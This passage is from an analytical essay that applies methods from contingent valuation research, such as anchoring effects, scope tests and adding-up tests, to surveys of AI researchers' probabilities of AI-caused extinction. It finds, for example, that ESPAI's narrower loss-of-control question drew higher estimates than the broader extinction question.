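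Anchoring also affects answers to questions that have a correct answer. Yoon and colleagues note that it replicates more reliably for factual questions, such as the length of the Mississippi, than for valuations. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, an analysis of 2,601 results from the social sciences, also reports a large average effect, although the effect is smaller or absent when the anchors are random numbers. Ariely and colleagues remark that anchoring studies seemed to show that people have no ready-made probabilities for unknown quantities. If people often construct their preferences on the spot, they probably construct their beliefs about unfamiliar subjects that way too.

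### Could 5% mean "I am worried"?

If a dollar amount can express concern for falcons, a probability of catastrophe might express concern about AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) call such probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers". They suspect that giving a high probability has become a way to show commitment to the cause in the AI safety community.

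Beliefs and wishes about AI go together. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of opinion. People in one cluster saw AI as a controllable tool, tended to think that catastrophic risks were overstated, and wanted advanced AI sooner. People in the other expected advanced systems to develop drives of their own and favoured caution. Most participants who wanted advanced AI soon agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving system, while most who never wanted it built disagreed.

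We would expect this if people answered every question from a general feeling about AI. We would also expect it if they reasoned well, because anyone who believes that the off switch will always work has less reason to delay. Field also found that the least concerned participants knew the least about safety research. They may be unworried because they haven't read the arguments, or the causation may run the other way. The sample was small, and many of its safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme, so the clusters may be less distinct in the wider field.

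ESPAI offers a better test of the idea that people give high numbers to show commitment to a cause. Researchers who had barely thought about smarter-than-human machines had no such cause, yet they gave the same 5% median as everyone else. According to AI Impacts, those who had thought about the subject "a lot" or "a great deal" gave similar or somewhat higher numbers. A wish to show commitment can't explain the median, though it may explain some very high answers.

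The same evidence barely weakens the milder idea that respondents turned a passing feeling into a number, because attitudes don't require much thought. The museum visitors priced the rescue of the peregrine falcon after reading two sentences about it, and a researcher who cannot remember thinking about superhuman machines must have formed a probability just as quickly.

Another ESPAI result suggests that respondents' probabilities express more than approval or disapproval of AI. Grace and colleagues report that 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI more likely than bad ones. If these optimists were simply expressing approval, they would presumably have put the chance of disaster near zero, yet 48% of them gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good outcomes. Respondents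 may still have been expressing a feeling that AI is momentous, which would raise both probabilities.

The median probability of extremely bad outcomes was 5% in both 2016 and 2023, although the expected date of HLMI moved 13 years closer between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. This stability is harder to interpret. If researchers were estimating the risk from what they knew about the technology, one might expect their estimate to have changed in some direction during the years that produced ChatGPT. It would stay the same if they used the number to mean "unlikely but serious", but it could also stay the same if they thought, reasonably, that the danger depends little on the date.

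Kahneman's method could help to answer this question. Researchers could ask one random group how concerned they are about each AI outcome on a list, and ask another how likely each outcome is. Concern should depend on how bad an outcome would be as well as how likely it is, so the two groups should rank the outcomes differently if some are likely but mild and others are terrible but unlikely. If the rankings were the same, the second group would probably be expressing concern when they gave probabilities.

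### Should governments use numbers like these?

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to take part in ESPAI after reading the questions. He told Scientific American, for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that he doubted most respondents were "performing a careful risk analysis", and noted that nobody asked them to support their predictions. He would rather see money go to careful research on each risk. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, did take part and regretted it because the questions did not specify how AI might cause extinction.

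Narayanan and Kapoor go further and argue that governments should ignore such surveys. They see three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. The first is to use past cases, as insurers do, but no past event resembles extinction by AI. The second is to use theory, as astronomers do when they combine physics with records of small impacts to estimate the danger from large asteroids, but AI has no comparable theory. That leaves the forecaster's personal judgement, which people might trust if the forecaster had been right before.

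They argue that even a good forecasting record would not help, because it would hide a habit of exaggerating small risks. They imagine two forecasters predicting events of every likelihood from 0 to 100%. Both know the true probabilities, but one never gives a probability below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the other forecaster is better.

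The number is so large because hardly any of the imagined events are rare. A test of only rare events would work much faster. If a forecaster gave 1% to each of 300 unrelated events that were really one-in-a-million chances, almost certainly none would happen. If 1% were correct, there would be only about a 5% chance that none happened. Such a test could therefore detect exaggeration in principle. But the paper's other objection still holds, because skill at forecasting 300 unrelated rare events may not carry over to AI.

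Their case also rests on the view that a state owes people reasons they can examine when it restricts what they may do, for instance by limiting the release of open AI models. An unexplained number is not such a reason. Households in a contingent valuation survey report preferences, which they need not defend. They are the ones who would pay the tax or lose the coast, so a government that counts their preferences treats them much as it treats voters. AI researchers report beliefs, and they have no similar standing, because a catastrophe would affect everyone. Their probabilities deserve extra weight only if they know something that other people do not.

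Grace again replies that policy rests on guesses about the future anyway. She also has a use for the survey that doesn't depend on the accuracy of its forecasts. In the AI Impacts FAQ, she recalls how often people have assumed that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction. The survey refutes that assumption even if every answer of 5% only expresses concern, because the assumption was about whether researchers are concerned.

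Her position is weaker when someone uses the 5% in a cost-benefit calculation, which she doesn't recommend. Like Dietterich, she would often prefer closer study of the risks. Narayanan and Kapoor also guess about something without precedent when they say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. They put the burden of proof on whoever wants to limit people's freedom. That is a defensible political principle, but it doesn't help estimate the size of the risk.

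### Giving a range

A middle position is to keep probabilities without requiring a single number. Philosophers and statisticians call this imprecise probability. If a ticket pays $100 when the event happens, someone who puts the probability at exactly 5% would buy it at any price below $5 and sell it at any price above $5. Someone whose belief runs from 1% to 10% would buy below $1, sell above $10, and do neither in between.

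Ariely and colleagues describe shoppers in similar terms. A student might have a range of $5 to $30 for an average bottle of wine. She would buy it below $5 and refuse it above $30, but her preferences don't determine whether she would buy it at $25, so an irrelevant number can sway her. A researcher whose probability of catastrophe ranges from 0.1% to 20% is in the same position when a survey allows only one figure.

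ESPAI's questions about dates don't solve this problem. Each respondent's three points express uncertainty about when HLMI will arrive, but each of the three probabilities is still exact.

Those who favour single numbers reply that a range can always be averaged. Suppose that a forecaster is 90% confident that the risk is 0.1% and thinks that otherwise it is 30%. Her average is (0.9 × 0.1%) + (0.1 × 30%), or about 3.1%, and she should bet on that figure. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that the usual scoring rules reward forecasters for reporting this average, even if the median, here 0.1%, is closer to what most people would call her true belief. A defender of ranges can add that her 90% may be as much of a guess as a single estimate of the risk.

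A range of probabilities settles some decisions but not others. If a safety measure is worth adopting only when the chance of catastrophe is at least 0.5%, someone whose range is 1% to 10% should support it. Someone whose range is 0.1% to 10% needs a further rule, such as preparing for the highest probability in the range or acting only if the measure is justified at every probability in the range. The choice between those rules depends on values as much as evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that do some good across the whole range of estimates, including those near zero. A reader replied under their essay that policies should also have to work if the risk turns out to be high.

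The ends of a range can be as arbitrary as a single number. A respondent who can't choose between 1% and 5% may find it just as hard to say whether her range begins at 0.1% or 0.01%. But a wide range would at least distinguish her from a colleague who has studied the question and settled on 5%. At present, the two count equally towards the median.

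## Do answers change enough when the event in question gets bigger?

People who care about birds should be willing to pay more to save many of them than to save a few. A scope test checks this by changing the amount of a good while keeping the rest of the question the same. The equivalent in a survey about AI is to compare a broad event with a narrower one it contains. For instance, a catastrophe from any cause must be at least as likely as one caused by AI.

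### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

After the Exxon Valdez spill, Exxon hired economists at the Research Triangle Institute to study whether contingent valuation could measure non-use value. One of them read in a newspaper that more birds had died from landing in ponds of waste oil in the middle of the United States than in the spill. The team thought the ponds would make a simple survey subject, and a less emotional one than the spill.

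In *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992) tested the idea at two Atlanta shopping malls. Respondents read about a proposed rule that would make owners cover the ponds with wire netting and would raise the prices of oil products. They then wrote down the most their household would agree to pay each year. The number of waterfowl that the nets would save varied randomly across questionnaires.

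| Birds saved each year | Share of local waterfowl, as described | Mean offer | Median offer | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | much less than 1% | $80 | $25 | 288 |
| 20,000 | less than 1% | $78 | $25 | 286 |
| 200,000 | about 2% | $88 | $25 | 281 |

The largest number of birds was a hundred times the smallest, but the mean offer for it was only 10% higher and the median was the same. William Desvousges recalls being surprised, because he had expected the survey to pass such a simple test. In a companion experiment, people offered about as much for centres that would limit the damage from small oil spills as for a larger system that would deal with spills of every size.

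The bird result is imprecise. Individual offers varied so much that the $8 difference between offers for the smallest and largest numbers of birds has a standard error of about $15. (A standard error is how much a result typically varies by chance, depending on who takes part.) The data are therefore consistent with no response at all, and also with an extra $37 for the 200,000 birds. The team calculated that the differences they saw would have been statistically significant with samples at least twice as large. One of their two statistical models put the value of saving 200,000 birds at $123, compared with about $80 for the smaller numbers, but they preferred the other model because it fitted the data better. Even so, these results rule out a rise in offers anywhere near a hundredfold.

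Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, raised several objections. People filled in the questionnaire by themselves in a shopping mall, which does not encourage close attention. They also saw percentages along with the numbers of birds, and anyone who thought in percentages saw a change from almost nothing to 2%. A few very large offers also strongly affected the means. Using figures that left out the most extreme tenth of the answers, Carson estimated that people would pay about $47 to save a negligible share of the birds and $64 to save 2% of them, a statistically significant rise.

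Desvousges and colleagues cite an argument that leaving out extreme answers biases the average when offers are lopsided, as these were, because the large amounts a few people would pay are part of the total value. Carson concedes that even the trimmed averages did not rise steadily with the number of birds. He writes that anyone willing to accept evidence from a quick mall survey should probably count this one as a case of insensitivity to scope.

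David Schkade and John Payne put the same bird questions to 87 people who talked aloud as they answered. The mean offers were $84, $62 and $122, so they did not rise steadily with the number of birds. Carson found that removing the two largest offers changed the means to $54, $62 and $88. He takes this as evidence that people do respond to the number of birds, but the study is weak evidence for either side because removing two of the 87 people can reverse its result.

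### Rescue equipment at three prices

In the same year as the bird study, Daniel Kahneman and the economist Jack Knetsch published a telephone survey about a related problem, which they called embedding. They asked some people what they would pay for better environmental services, a category meant to include preparing for disasters. These people then said how much of their total should go to disaster preparedness, and how much of that to rescue equipment and staff. Other people started further down the list. Carson reproduces the mean answers:

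| | Started with environmental services | Started with disaster preparedness | Asked only about rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental services | $136 | | |
| Disaster preparedness | $29 | $152 | |
| Rescue equipment and staff | $14 | $75 | $123 |

Respondents valued the same rescue equipment at $14, $75 or $123, depending on what they had already considered. Kahneman and Knetsch concluded that respondents were buying moral satisfaction, the good feeling of contributing to a cause, and that almost any cause would provide it.

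Carson replies that the bottom row of the table is what economic theory predicts, because someone who has already committed money to a broad programme has less left to spend and less need of any one part. The scope test is to compare the amounts each group gave first, which were $136 for environmental services, $152 for disaster preparedness and $123 for rescue equipment. Respondents valued disaster preparedness more than rescue equipment, as they should, but valued environmental services slightly less than disaster preparedness. Carson thinks this is because people who heard "environmental services" had little reason to suppose that it covered disasters, so they probably didn't see disaster preparedness as part of it, as the researchers did.

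Kahneman and Knetsch also repeated an older finding that people in Toronto would pay only slightly more to protect the fish in all of Ontario's lakes than in one small area of the province. Carson checked the graph behind Kahneman's claim and read off a difference of about 50%. No one had published a statistical test of the claim, although other authors had cited it as fact.

### Asking different people or the same person

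The bird study compared separate groups that each saw a single number. Researchers can also ask one person about several amounts in turn. People nearly always pass this second test, but critics of contingent valuation give it little weight, because anyone who sees 2,000 birds and then 200,000 can tell that the second answer should be higher.

Carson gives a counterexample. A survey about Mono Lake in California asked people to value three successive rises in the water level. They valued the second rise more than the first, but the third much less than either. The third would have toppled many of the mineral towers the lake is famous for. The respondents were evidently paying attention to the details rather than adding something for each extra step.

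A comparison between groups can also be unfairly hard to pass. In a foreword to the 2010 edition of the bird study, Kevin Boyle, who co-wrote the study, points out that shoppers can usually see the alternatives side by side, whereas respondents who see one level of damage have nothing to compare it with. But comparing answers from the same people isn't always an easier test. In *Internal and external scope in willingness-to-pay estimates for threatened and endangered wildlife* (1999), separate groups passed the test and paired answers from the same people failed it, which surprised the researchers.

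For surveys of AI researchers, comparing groups that are each asked about one event more closely matches how people use the results. An ESPAI respondent sees one version of the extinction question, with no broader or narrower event beside it, and journalists quote the median for that version. Asking one person about several events tests whether people can order their probabilities correctly when the survey helps them do so.

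### How large a response is enough?

By 1997, Carson had collected at least 19 successful scope tests for goods with substantial non-use value, so surveys about things people never use do not always fail the test. His list includes reanalyses of two studies that critics had presented as failures, and it counts a test as successful if chance would produce the result less than one time in ten, a lenient standard.

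Statistical significance was also the wrong test, as the NOAA panel explained in an addendum to its report. It depends on the number of respondents as well as the size of the difference. Lopes and Kipperberg (2020) point out in *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation* that the panel instead wanted to reject surveys whose estimates were "implausibly unresponsive" to the size of the damage. Applying this standard requires some idea of how large a plausible response would be.

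Desvousges, Mathews and Train (2012), in *Adequate responsiveness to scope in contingent valuation*, reviewed the published scope tests and could judge the size of the response in only three studies. They thought it was too small in all three, including one that had passed the usual test. Chapman, Bishop and colleagues, who ran that study, replied in *On the adequacy of scope test results* (2016) that the critics had misinterpreted it. Desvousges, Mathews and Train wanted researchers to use adding-up tests more often.

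Whitehead (2016), in *Plausible responsiveness to scope in contingent valuation*, proposed a simpler measure called scope elasticity, the percentage change in willingness to pay for each 1% change in the amount of the good. If people would pay twice as much for twice as many birds, the elasticity is 1. In the bird study, a hundredfold increase in the number of birds raised mean willingness to pay by 10%, an elasticity of about 0.02. Economists have not agreed on a minimum. According to Lopes and Kipperberg, some accept anything reliably above zero, while others have suggested 0.2 or 0.5. Accepting anything above zero hardly improves on the old test. If saving 2,000 birds is worth $80, an elasticity of 0.2 would make saving 200,000 worth about $200, and an elasticity of 0.5 would make it worth $800.

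Economic theory doesn't set a minimum for how much answers should change when the good gets bigger. Amiran and Hagen (2010), in *The scope trials*, showed that people with ordinary, consistent preferences can have a response arbitrarily close to zero. This happens when no amount of the environmental good could make up for losing nearly everything else they buy. Amiran and Hagen conclude that failing a scope test doesn't by itself invalidate a survey, but that a small response isn't always acceptable either. In a survey about giant pandas, people would pay 72 cents a hectare for the first five hectares of habitat, but almost nothing for another hectare once the pandas had 200.

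Lopes and Kipperberg found 13 explanations in earlier research for why people's answers change little with the size of the event, and tried several of them on their own survey about oil spills in Arctic Norway. People offered 1,869 kroner to prevent a very large spill and 1,086 to prevent a small one, and this was the only significant difference among four sizes of spill. The results improved when the analysis accounted for how likely each person thought the plan was to work. In an earlier study of horse farms in Kentucky, people valued saving all the farms less than saving three-quarters of them, perhaps because they did not believe that anyone could save them all. These explanations are sensible, but with 13 to choose from, a defender of contingent valuation can nearly always find one that fits after seeing the results.

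Answers that change too little with the size of the event are harder to excuse in forecasts than in valuations, because tastes can't make part of an event more likely than the whole. The probability of the part divided by the probability of the whole is also a natural measure of how much forecasts change. This ratio is the share of the danger that the part accounts for, so it can't exceed 100%, and readers can judge whether it is plausible.

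### Three questions about extinction

ESPAI already contains a scope test between groups, because each respondent in 2023 received one of three questions about extinction. The medians and means below come from AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), and the other figures come from Grace and colleagues.

| Cause of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% | Respondents |
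|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% | 47% | 1,321 |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 10% | 19.4% | 51% | 661 |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% | 41% | 655 |

The event in the first row seems to include the other two. If people lose control of an AI system and it wipes them out, then advances in AI have led to human extinction. Extinction at any time also includes extinction within the next 100 years. The first row should therefore have the highest figures, but those for the question about control are higher on every measure.

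The doubling of the median exaggerates the problem. Respondents like round numbers, so when the share who give at least 10% passes one half, the median can jump straight from 5% to 10%. Here that share differs by only 4 percentage points. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.47 × 0.53 / 1,321 + 0.51 × 0.49 / 661) ≈ 0.024

or 2.4 percentage points, so the gap is about 1.7 standard errors. If the two groups really held the same views, chance would produce a gap at least this large, in one direction or the other, about one time in eleven. This is suggestive but not strong evidence.

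The difference between the means is harder to attribute to chance. It is 3.2 points, which would be 1.7 standard errors even if every respondent had answered either 0% or 100%, the widest possible spread. Real answers are less spread out, so the difference must be more than 1.7 standard errors. Taken at face value, the means imply that the danger from loss of control is 120% of the total danger from AI, which is impossible because the total includes loss of control.

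The comparison involving time turned out better. Adding the words "within the next 100 years" lowered the share of respondents who gave at least 10% from 47% to 41%. That gap is in the right direction and is about 2.5 standard errors, which would occur by chance only about one time in ninety. The means imply that 89% of the danger falls within the next century, which is reasonable for researchers whose combined forecast gives HLMI an even chance of arriving by 2047. Both medians are 5%, so a reader who looked only at medians would miss this effect and overrate the test that ESPAI failed.

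### Did respondents see one event inside another?

Kahneman and Knetsch's respondents may not have known that environmental services included disaster preparedness. ESPAI respondents could likewise have thought that neither of the events they were asked about included the other. "AI advances causing human extinction" might suggest that the technology itself does the damage, while "human inability to control" AI describes a human failure. Someone who blames careless developers rather than AI could give the second event a higher probability without contradicting themselves.

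Another possibility is that some people thought the question about control was asking them to assume that humans cannot control advanced AI, and then say how likely extinction is. That probability could easily be higher than the probability of extinction from AI overall, which also covers cases where humans keep control. But if most people had read the question this way, the answers would probably have risen by much more than they did.

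The more troubling explanation is that respondents understood both questions but gave the narrower event a higher probability because it was easier to imagine. The question about control describes a way the outcome could happen, which the basic question doesn't, and a researcher who hadn't thought of one may find the outcome more likely after reading it. In that case, the familiar 5% leaves out some risk that the same people would have counted if reminded of it. But the reminder might equally have made them overestimate the risk. The test shows that the two sets of answers are inconsistent, but not which set to correct.

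Grace and colleagues describe the answers to the three questions as mostly consistent, and compare them with answers to a fourth. Nearly all respondents also divided 100% among five possible long-run effects of HLMI, the worst being "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The mean for that category was 9%, and 38% of respondents gave it at least 10%. The category appears to cover more than the extinction questions do, and the question assumes that HLMI arrives, so the answers should have been higher, not lower. But some people may have counted disempowerment as "on balance bad", and dividing 100% among five categories may have reduced each number.

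The same people answered this question and one of the extinction questions, and AI Impacts has published the anonymised answers, so anybody could check how many respondents gave the narrower event the higher probability. For the question about control, a new survey would have to show people both versions, or ask them directly whether extinction through loss of control counts as extinction caused by AI.

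### From 2030 to 2100

LEAP allows a test within persons, because in its ninth wave, in mid-2026, panellists gave the probability of a catastrophe by several dates and under both slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030. A catastrophe here means that more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute reports these medians for experts:

| Event | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
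|---|---|---|---|
| AI-related catastrophe, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| AI-related catastrophe, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Catastrophe from any cause, rapid progress | | | 15% |

The medians rise with the date, and they are higher for a catastrophe from any cause than for one from AI, as they should be. Answers about smaller disasters are also consistent with these medians. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. Any AI catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would also meet that definition, and its probability is far lower in both scenarios.

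Converting the answers into yearly risks helps show whether they rise by a sensible amount. Under rapid progress, a 1% chance of catastrophe over the four and a half years to the end of 2030 is about 0.2% a year. The total rises to 5% by 2050, which means a world still safe in 2030 has a 4 in 99 chance of catastrophe over the next twenty years, again about 0.2% a year. The total then rises to 10% by 2100, so a world still safe in 2050 has a 5 in 95 chance over the next fifty years, or about 0.1% a year. If the risk had stayed at 0.2% a year, the total by 2100 would have been about 14%.

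A forecaster who ignored the date would have given 2050 and 2100 the same probability, but these medians differ substantially. The fall in yearly risk is also easy to defend, since a world that has lived with very capable AI for two decades may have learned to manage it. Respondents may also simply have picked 1%, 5% and 10% as a convenient series of round numbers. Under slow progress, the yearly risk is about 0.02% until 2030, 0.05% from 2030 to 2050, and 0.02% afterwards, which makes sense if dangerous AI arrives later in that scenario.

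But a median at one date and a median at another need not come from the same person. Suppose the panel had three members:

| Panellist | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 2% | 30% |
| B | 0% | 5% | 6% |
| C | 3% | 9% | 10% |
| Median | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The bottom row matches the LEAP medians for rapid progress, and each of its figures comes from a different person. These medians suggest that the yearly risk halves after 2050, but panellist A expects it to rise more than tenfold then, and B expects it to almost vanish. The yearly risks calculated above from the published medians may therefore not match any expert's view.

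The institute avoided this problem in another part of its analysis by first calculating, for each panellist, the share of the total risk of catastrophe by 2100 that came from AI, and then taking the median. The median share was 67% under rapid progress and about 30% under slow progress. Applying the same method to yearly risks would show how many panellists expect the danger to fall over time, and whether any of them gave answers that violate the rules of probability.

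The LEAP medians also bear on whether people can tell small probabilities apart. They run from 0.08% to 10%, more than a hundredfold, so panellists do not treat 1% as the lowest number worth writing down. The institute summarises the effect of rapid progress as a roughly fivefold increase in risk, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the increase is more than twelvefold. Panellists considered several dates and both scenarios, so these ratios may be more trustworthy than the level of any single number, since a panellist could divide every answer by ten and keep nearly the same pattern.

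### Two years or thirty

ESPAI also asked some respondents about two time horizons at once. Assuming that HLMI exists, they gave the chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically, for example tenfold, within two years and within thirty. The medians were 20% and 80%. Others gave the chance that machines would become vastly better than humans at all professions within the same periods, with medians of 10% and 60%.

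These answers rise a lot when the period is longer, though less than a constant rate would imply. An event with a 20% chance of happening in any two-year period has about a 96% chance of happening within thirty years, and one with a 10% chance has about a 79% chance. The lower answers may be reasonable, because someone may be unsure whether a dramatic speed-up is possible at all. Each two years that pass without one should make that person think it less likely in the next two. A forecaster with this doubt will respond less to extra years than one who is sure of the rate, just as someone who wants only a little panda habitat will respond less to extra hectares.

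How much a probability should rise over a longer period therefore depends on what the forecaster believes, and outsiders can rarely determine the right increase. They can still ask the forecaster what beliefs explain an odd pattern, such as nearly the same probability for ten years as for a hundred.

The scope test applies more strictly to AI surveys than to contingent valuation. In contingent valuation, people who offer only slightly more for a larger plan may simply not want the extra much, and people who offer less for it may not believe in it. But respondents who understand that one event is part of another can't justify giving the part a higher probability. Answers to ESPAI's question about control appear to fail this test, although chance or a misreading could still explain the result. Until someone repeats the comparison with clearer wording, anyone who quotes the survey's 5% should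 also quote the 10% from the control question.

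## Do the answers for the parts add up to the answer for the whole?

Suppose that a household would pay at most $50 for a partial clean-up of a polluted river. With the river partly clean and the $50 gone, it would pay at most $30 more to finish the job. After both payments the household is exactly as well off as it was at the start, so the most it would pay for a complete clean-up is $80. In general, if WTP stands for willingness to pay,

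WTP(whole) = WTP(first part) + WTP(second part, for someone who already has the first part and has paid for it)

The adding-up test checks whether survey answers satisfy this equation. It is stricter than a scope test, which requires only that people value the whole at least as much as a part.

Peter Diamond described in 1996 how to run the test with three random groups. One group values a partial clean-up of a river. Another is told that the government has already committed itself to the partial clean-up, and what this will cost them, and then values finishing the job. The third values the complete clean-up. Whitehead (2017), in *A Comment on "An Adding Up Test on Contingent Valuations"*, stresses that people must be told what they already have and have already paid. Otherwise, everyone answers as if the river were still dirty and they had paid nothing. Consistent people can then give values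 for the parts that total more than the value for the whole, because one clean stretch of river may make the next less valuable (a substitution effect) and paying for it leaves less money for anything else (an income effect).

### Wilderness areas

Diamond and Hausman had run such tests with Gregory Leonard and Mike Denning for Exxon's 1993 volume. They asked some people what they would pay to protect a single wilderness area in the western United States from development, and asked others about several areas together. They concluded that the amounts for the single areas added up to more than people would pay for the same areas as a package.

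Carson objects that this conclusion depends on the team's earlier finding that offers for three areas, of 1.3 million, 1 million and 0.7 million acres, did not differ significantly. When Carson and Nicholas Flores took the sizes into account, they found that offers rose by about $42 per million acres. They argue that the team's other tests are valid only if people value the three areas equally.

The same data show clear sensitivity to scope. People offered an average of $28.54 to protect the Selway-Bitterroot area and $78.90 to protect all 57 areas. Selway-Bitterroot has about a tenth of the total acreage but attracted more than a third of the money. That disproportion may not mean the answers fail to add up, because neither group said what the other 56 areas would be worth once Selway-Bitterroot was safe.

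### A river and a lake in Oklahoma

William Desvousges, Kristy Mathews and Kenneth Train published a more direct test in 2015, with funding from BP. They adapted a survey that other economists had designed for a lawsuit over poultry litter, which had polluted a river and a lake in Oklahoma. Treating the water with alum would return both to their condition in about 1960, forty years sooner than nature would. Desvousges, Mathews and Train divided this improvement into four parts and asked a separate group about each, changing little except the number of years. Whitehead (2017), in *A Comment on "Reply to 'On the adequacy of scope test results'"*, reproduces their estimates:

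| What the household would pay for | Mean willingness to pay |
|---|---|
| Whole programme: river restored in 10 years instead of 50, lake in 20 instead of 60 | $200 |
| River restored in 10 years instead of 50 | $187 |
| Lake restored in 50 years instead of 60 | $97 |
| Two further steps, bringing the lake's recovery forward to 20 years | $144 and $181 |
| Total for the four parts | $609 |

The amounts people say they would pay for the parts add up to three times the amount they say they would pay for the whole. They would apparently pay almost as much to restore the river alone as to restore both the river and the lake.

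Whitehead replies that the survey did not meet Diamond's conditions. For example, people who valued the first ten years of the lake's recovery read that the river would return to normal in 10 years as a natural result of a ban on spreading litter, not because they had paid for it. He argues that in that case theory predicts a total above $200, so the result supports contingent valuation.

Desvousges, Mathews and Train (2020), in *Reply to Whitehead*, respond that people who valued a later part knew the earlier parts were coming, so their answers already allowed for substitution. They seem to be right, because a restored river changes the value of a restored lake whatever the reason for the river's recovery.

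Whitehead is right that nobody had paid for the earlier parts, but the income effect would have to be very large to explain the gap. If the whole is worth $200 and the river $187, the lake should be worth $13 to someone who has paid for the river. People who had not paid valued the three lake improvements at $422 in total, so spending $187 would have to cut a household's willingness to pay for the lake by 97%. Desvousges and colleagues simulated the effect of the lost income and found it too small to matter.

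Whitehead suspects that households have a small budget for the environment, and that $187 might nearly use it up. That would explain the numbers, and people do budget this way for holidays and clothes. But if he is right, the value of cleaning a lake depends on what other environmental programmes a household has paid for recently, which makes it hard for an agency to add up the benefits of several programmes.

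### Can the statistics explain it?

The highest price in the survey was $405, and about 45% of those asked to pay it for the whole programme said yes. The $200 estimate comes from a cautious method that treats each of them as willing to pay only $405, even if they would pay more. The estimate for the whole therefore can't exceed $405 per household, while the estimates for four parts could add up to $1,620. This limit can make consistent answers look inconsistent. But to close the gap between the whole and the sum of its parts, that 45% would have to be willing to pay about $1,300 each on average for the whole programme, even if nobody would pay more than $405 for any part.

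Whitehead tried other ways of estimating the averages:

| Method | Whole | Total for the parts |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious minimum | $200 | $610 |
| Smooth curve, negative values allowed | $250 | $418 |
| Smooth curve, positive values only | $434 | $1,114 |
| Curve based on the logarithm of the price, medians | $201 | $359 |

Chance could explain the gap when Whitehead allowed negative values and when he used medians. Desvousges and colleagues criticize both methods. Allowing negative values means assuming that some people would want compensation for a clean-up, and it values the first ten years of the lake's recovery at minus $49. They object to the medians because the median of a sum can be far from the sum of the medians. When they used Whitehead's model to simulate the total for the four parts, the median was $4,904, compared with $359 in the table.

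Whitehead accepts the point about medians, but calculates that the median for the whole programme could be anywhere from $54 to $9,558, which includes $4,904. He blames the small sample. Each version of the survey had about 33 respondents per price, and his rule of thumb is more than 40. Dividing the programme into two parts instead of four would have allowed larger groups.

In every row of the table, the parts add up to at least two-thirds more than the whole. Whitehead's methods widen the margin of error but don't reverse the result, so this is some evidence of a real failure to add up, though it comes from a small online survey. He also notes that researchers have had trouble getting people's values for ordinary market goods to add up in laboratory experiments. If so, the problem may be how people value things in general.

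### Why probabilities fail to add up

If a researcher gives AI a 3% chance of causing extinction and nuclear war a 1% chance, and the two events can't both happen, the chance that one or the other happens must be 4%. An income effect can't justify a different answer, because she hasn't spent any money by giving the first probability.

If causes of extinction overlap, a forecaster's probabilities for each can total more than her probability of extinction from any cause without her making an error. For example, if someone uses AI to design a virus that kills everybody, she could count the event under both AI and engineered pathogens. A survey's designers can prevent this double counting by stating which heading such cases belong under.

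The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler showed in 1994 that people's probabilities often fail to add up even without overlap. They called their explanation support theory. According to the theory, people judge descriptions of events, and each description calls to mind a certain amount of supporting evidence. If s(A) is the support for a description A, the judged probability that A is true, and not its alternative B, is

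P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Psychologists use the term "unpacking" for replacing a general description with a list of its components. Unpacking reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked, so they tend to judge death from "heart disease, cancer or some other natural cause" more probable than death from "natural causes", although the two mean the same. The probabilities tend to add up to even more when people judge each component separately.

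In one experiment, Tversky and Koehler asked Stanford students about the cause of death of a randomly chosen person. Students who judged natural causes as a single category gave them an average probability of 58%. Others gave 22% to heart disease, 18% to cancer and 33% to other natural causes, for a total of 73%. The probability given to unnatural causes rose from 32% as a single category to 53% when students judged accidents, homicide and other unnatural causes separately.

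A list of examples can also lower the answer if the examples are atypical, as Steven Sloman and colleagues found in 2004, perhaps because people concentrate on the weak examples and neglect the rest of the category. A survey that described several plausible routes to an AI catastrophe would probably get higher numbers than one that described none, but one that described only far-fetched routes might get lower numbers.

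In 2005, Craig Fox and Robert Clemen demonstrated a related bias called partition dependence. When people divide 100% among several categories, they seem to start from equal shares, such as 50% each for two categories or 20% each for five, and then adjust too little for what they know. Splitting rain into light rain and heavy rain can therefore raise the total probability people give to rain, while splitting dry weather into sunny and cloudy can lower it. In their studies, the bias was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed it.

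### Five outcomes of HLMI

ESPAI's question about the long-run effects of HLMI offered five categories: extremely good, on balance good, more or less neutral, on balance bad, and extremely bad. The mean for "extremely bad" was 9%. About half of the same people, chosen at random, also answered the direct question about extinction or similar disempowerment, and their mean was 16.2%. "Extremely bad" is the broader category, so its mean should have been higher, but the mean for the direct question was nearly twice as high.

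Grace and colleagues regard the answers to the two questions as close. They suggest that most of the extremely bad outcomes respondents imagined may have involved extinction or similar disempowerment. The medians fit that reading, since both are 5%, but the means don't, because the mean for extinction or similar disempowerment (16.2%) is higher than the mean for extremely bad outcomes (9%).

One possible excuse is that AI could wipe out humanity before anyone builds HLMI. The direct question covers this case and the five-outcome question excludes it. But suppose researchers think there is a 90% chance that HLMI will ever exist, and that extinction has a 9% chance if it does. To reach 16.2% overall, they would have to put the chance of extinction by AI at 81% if HLMI never exists:

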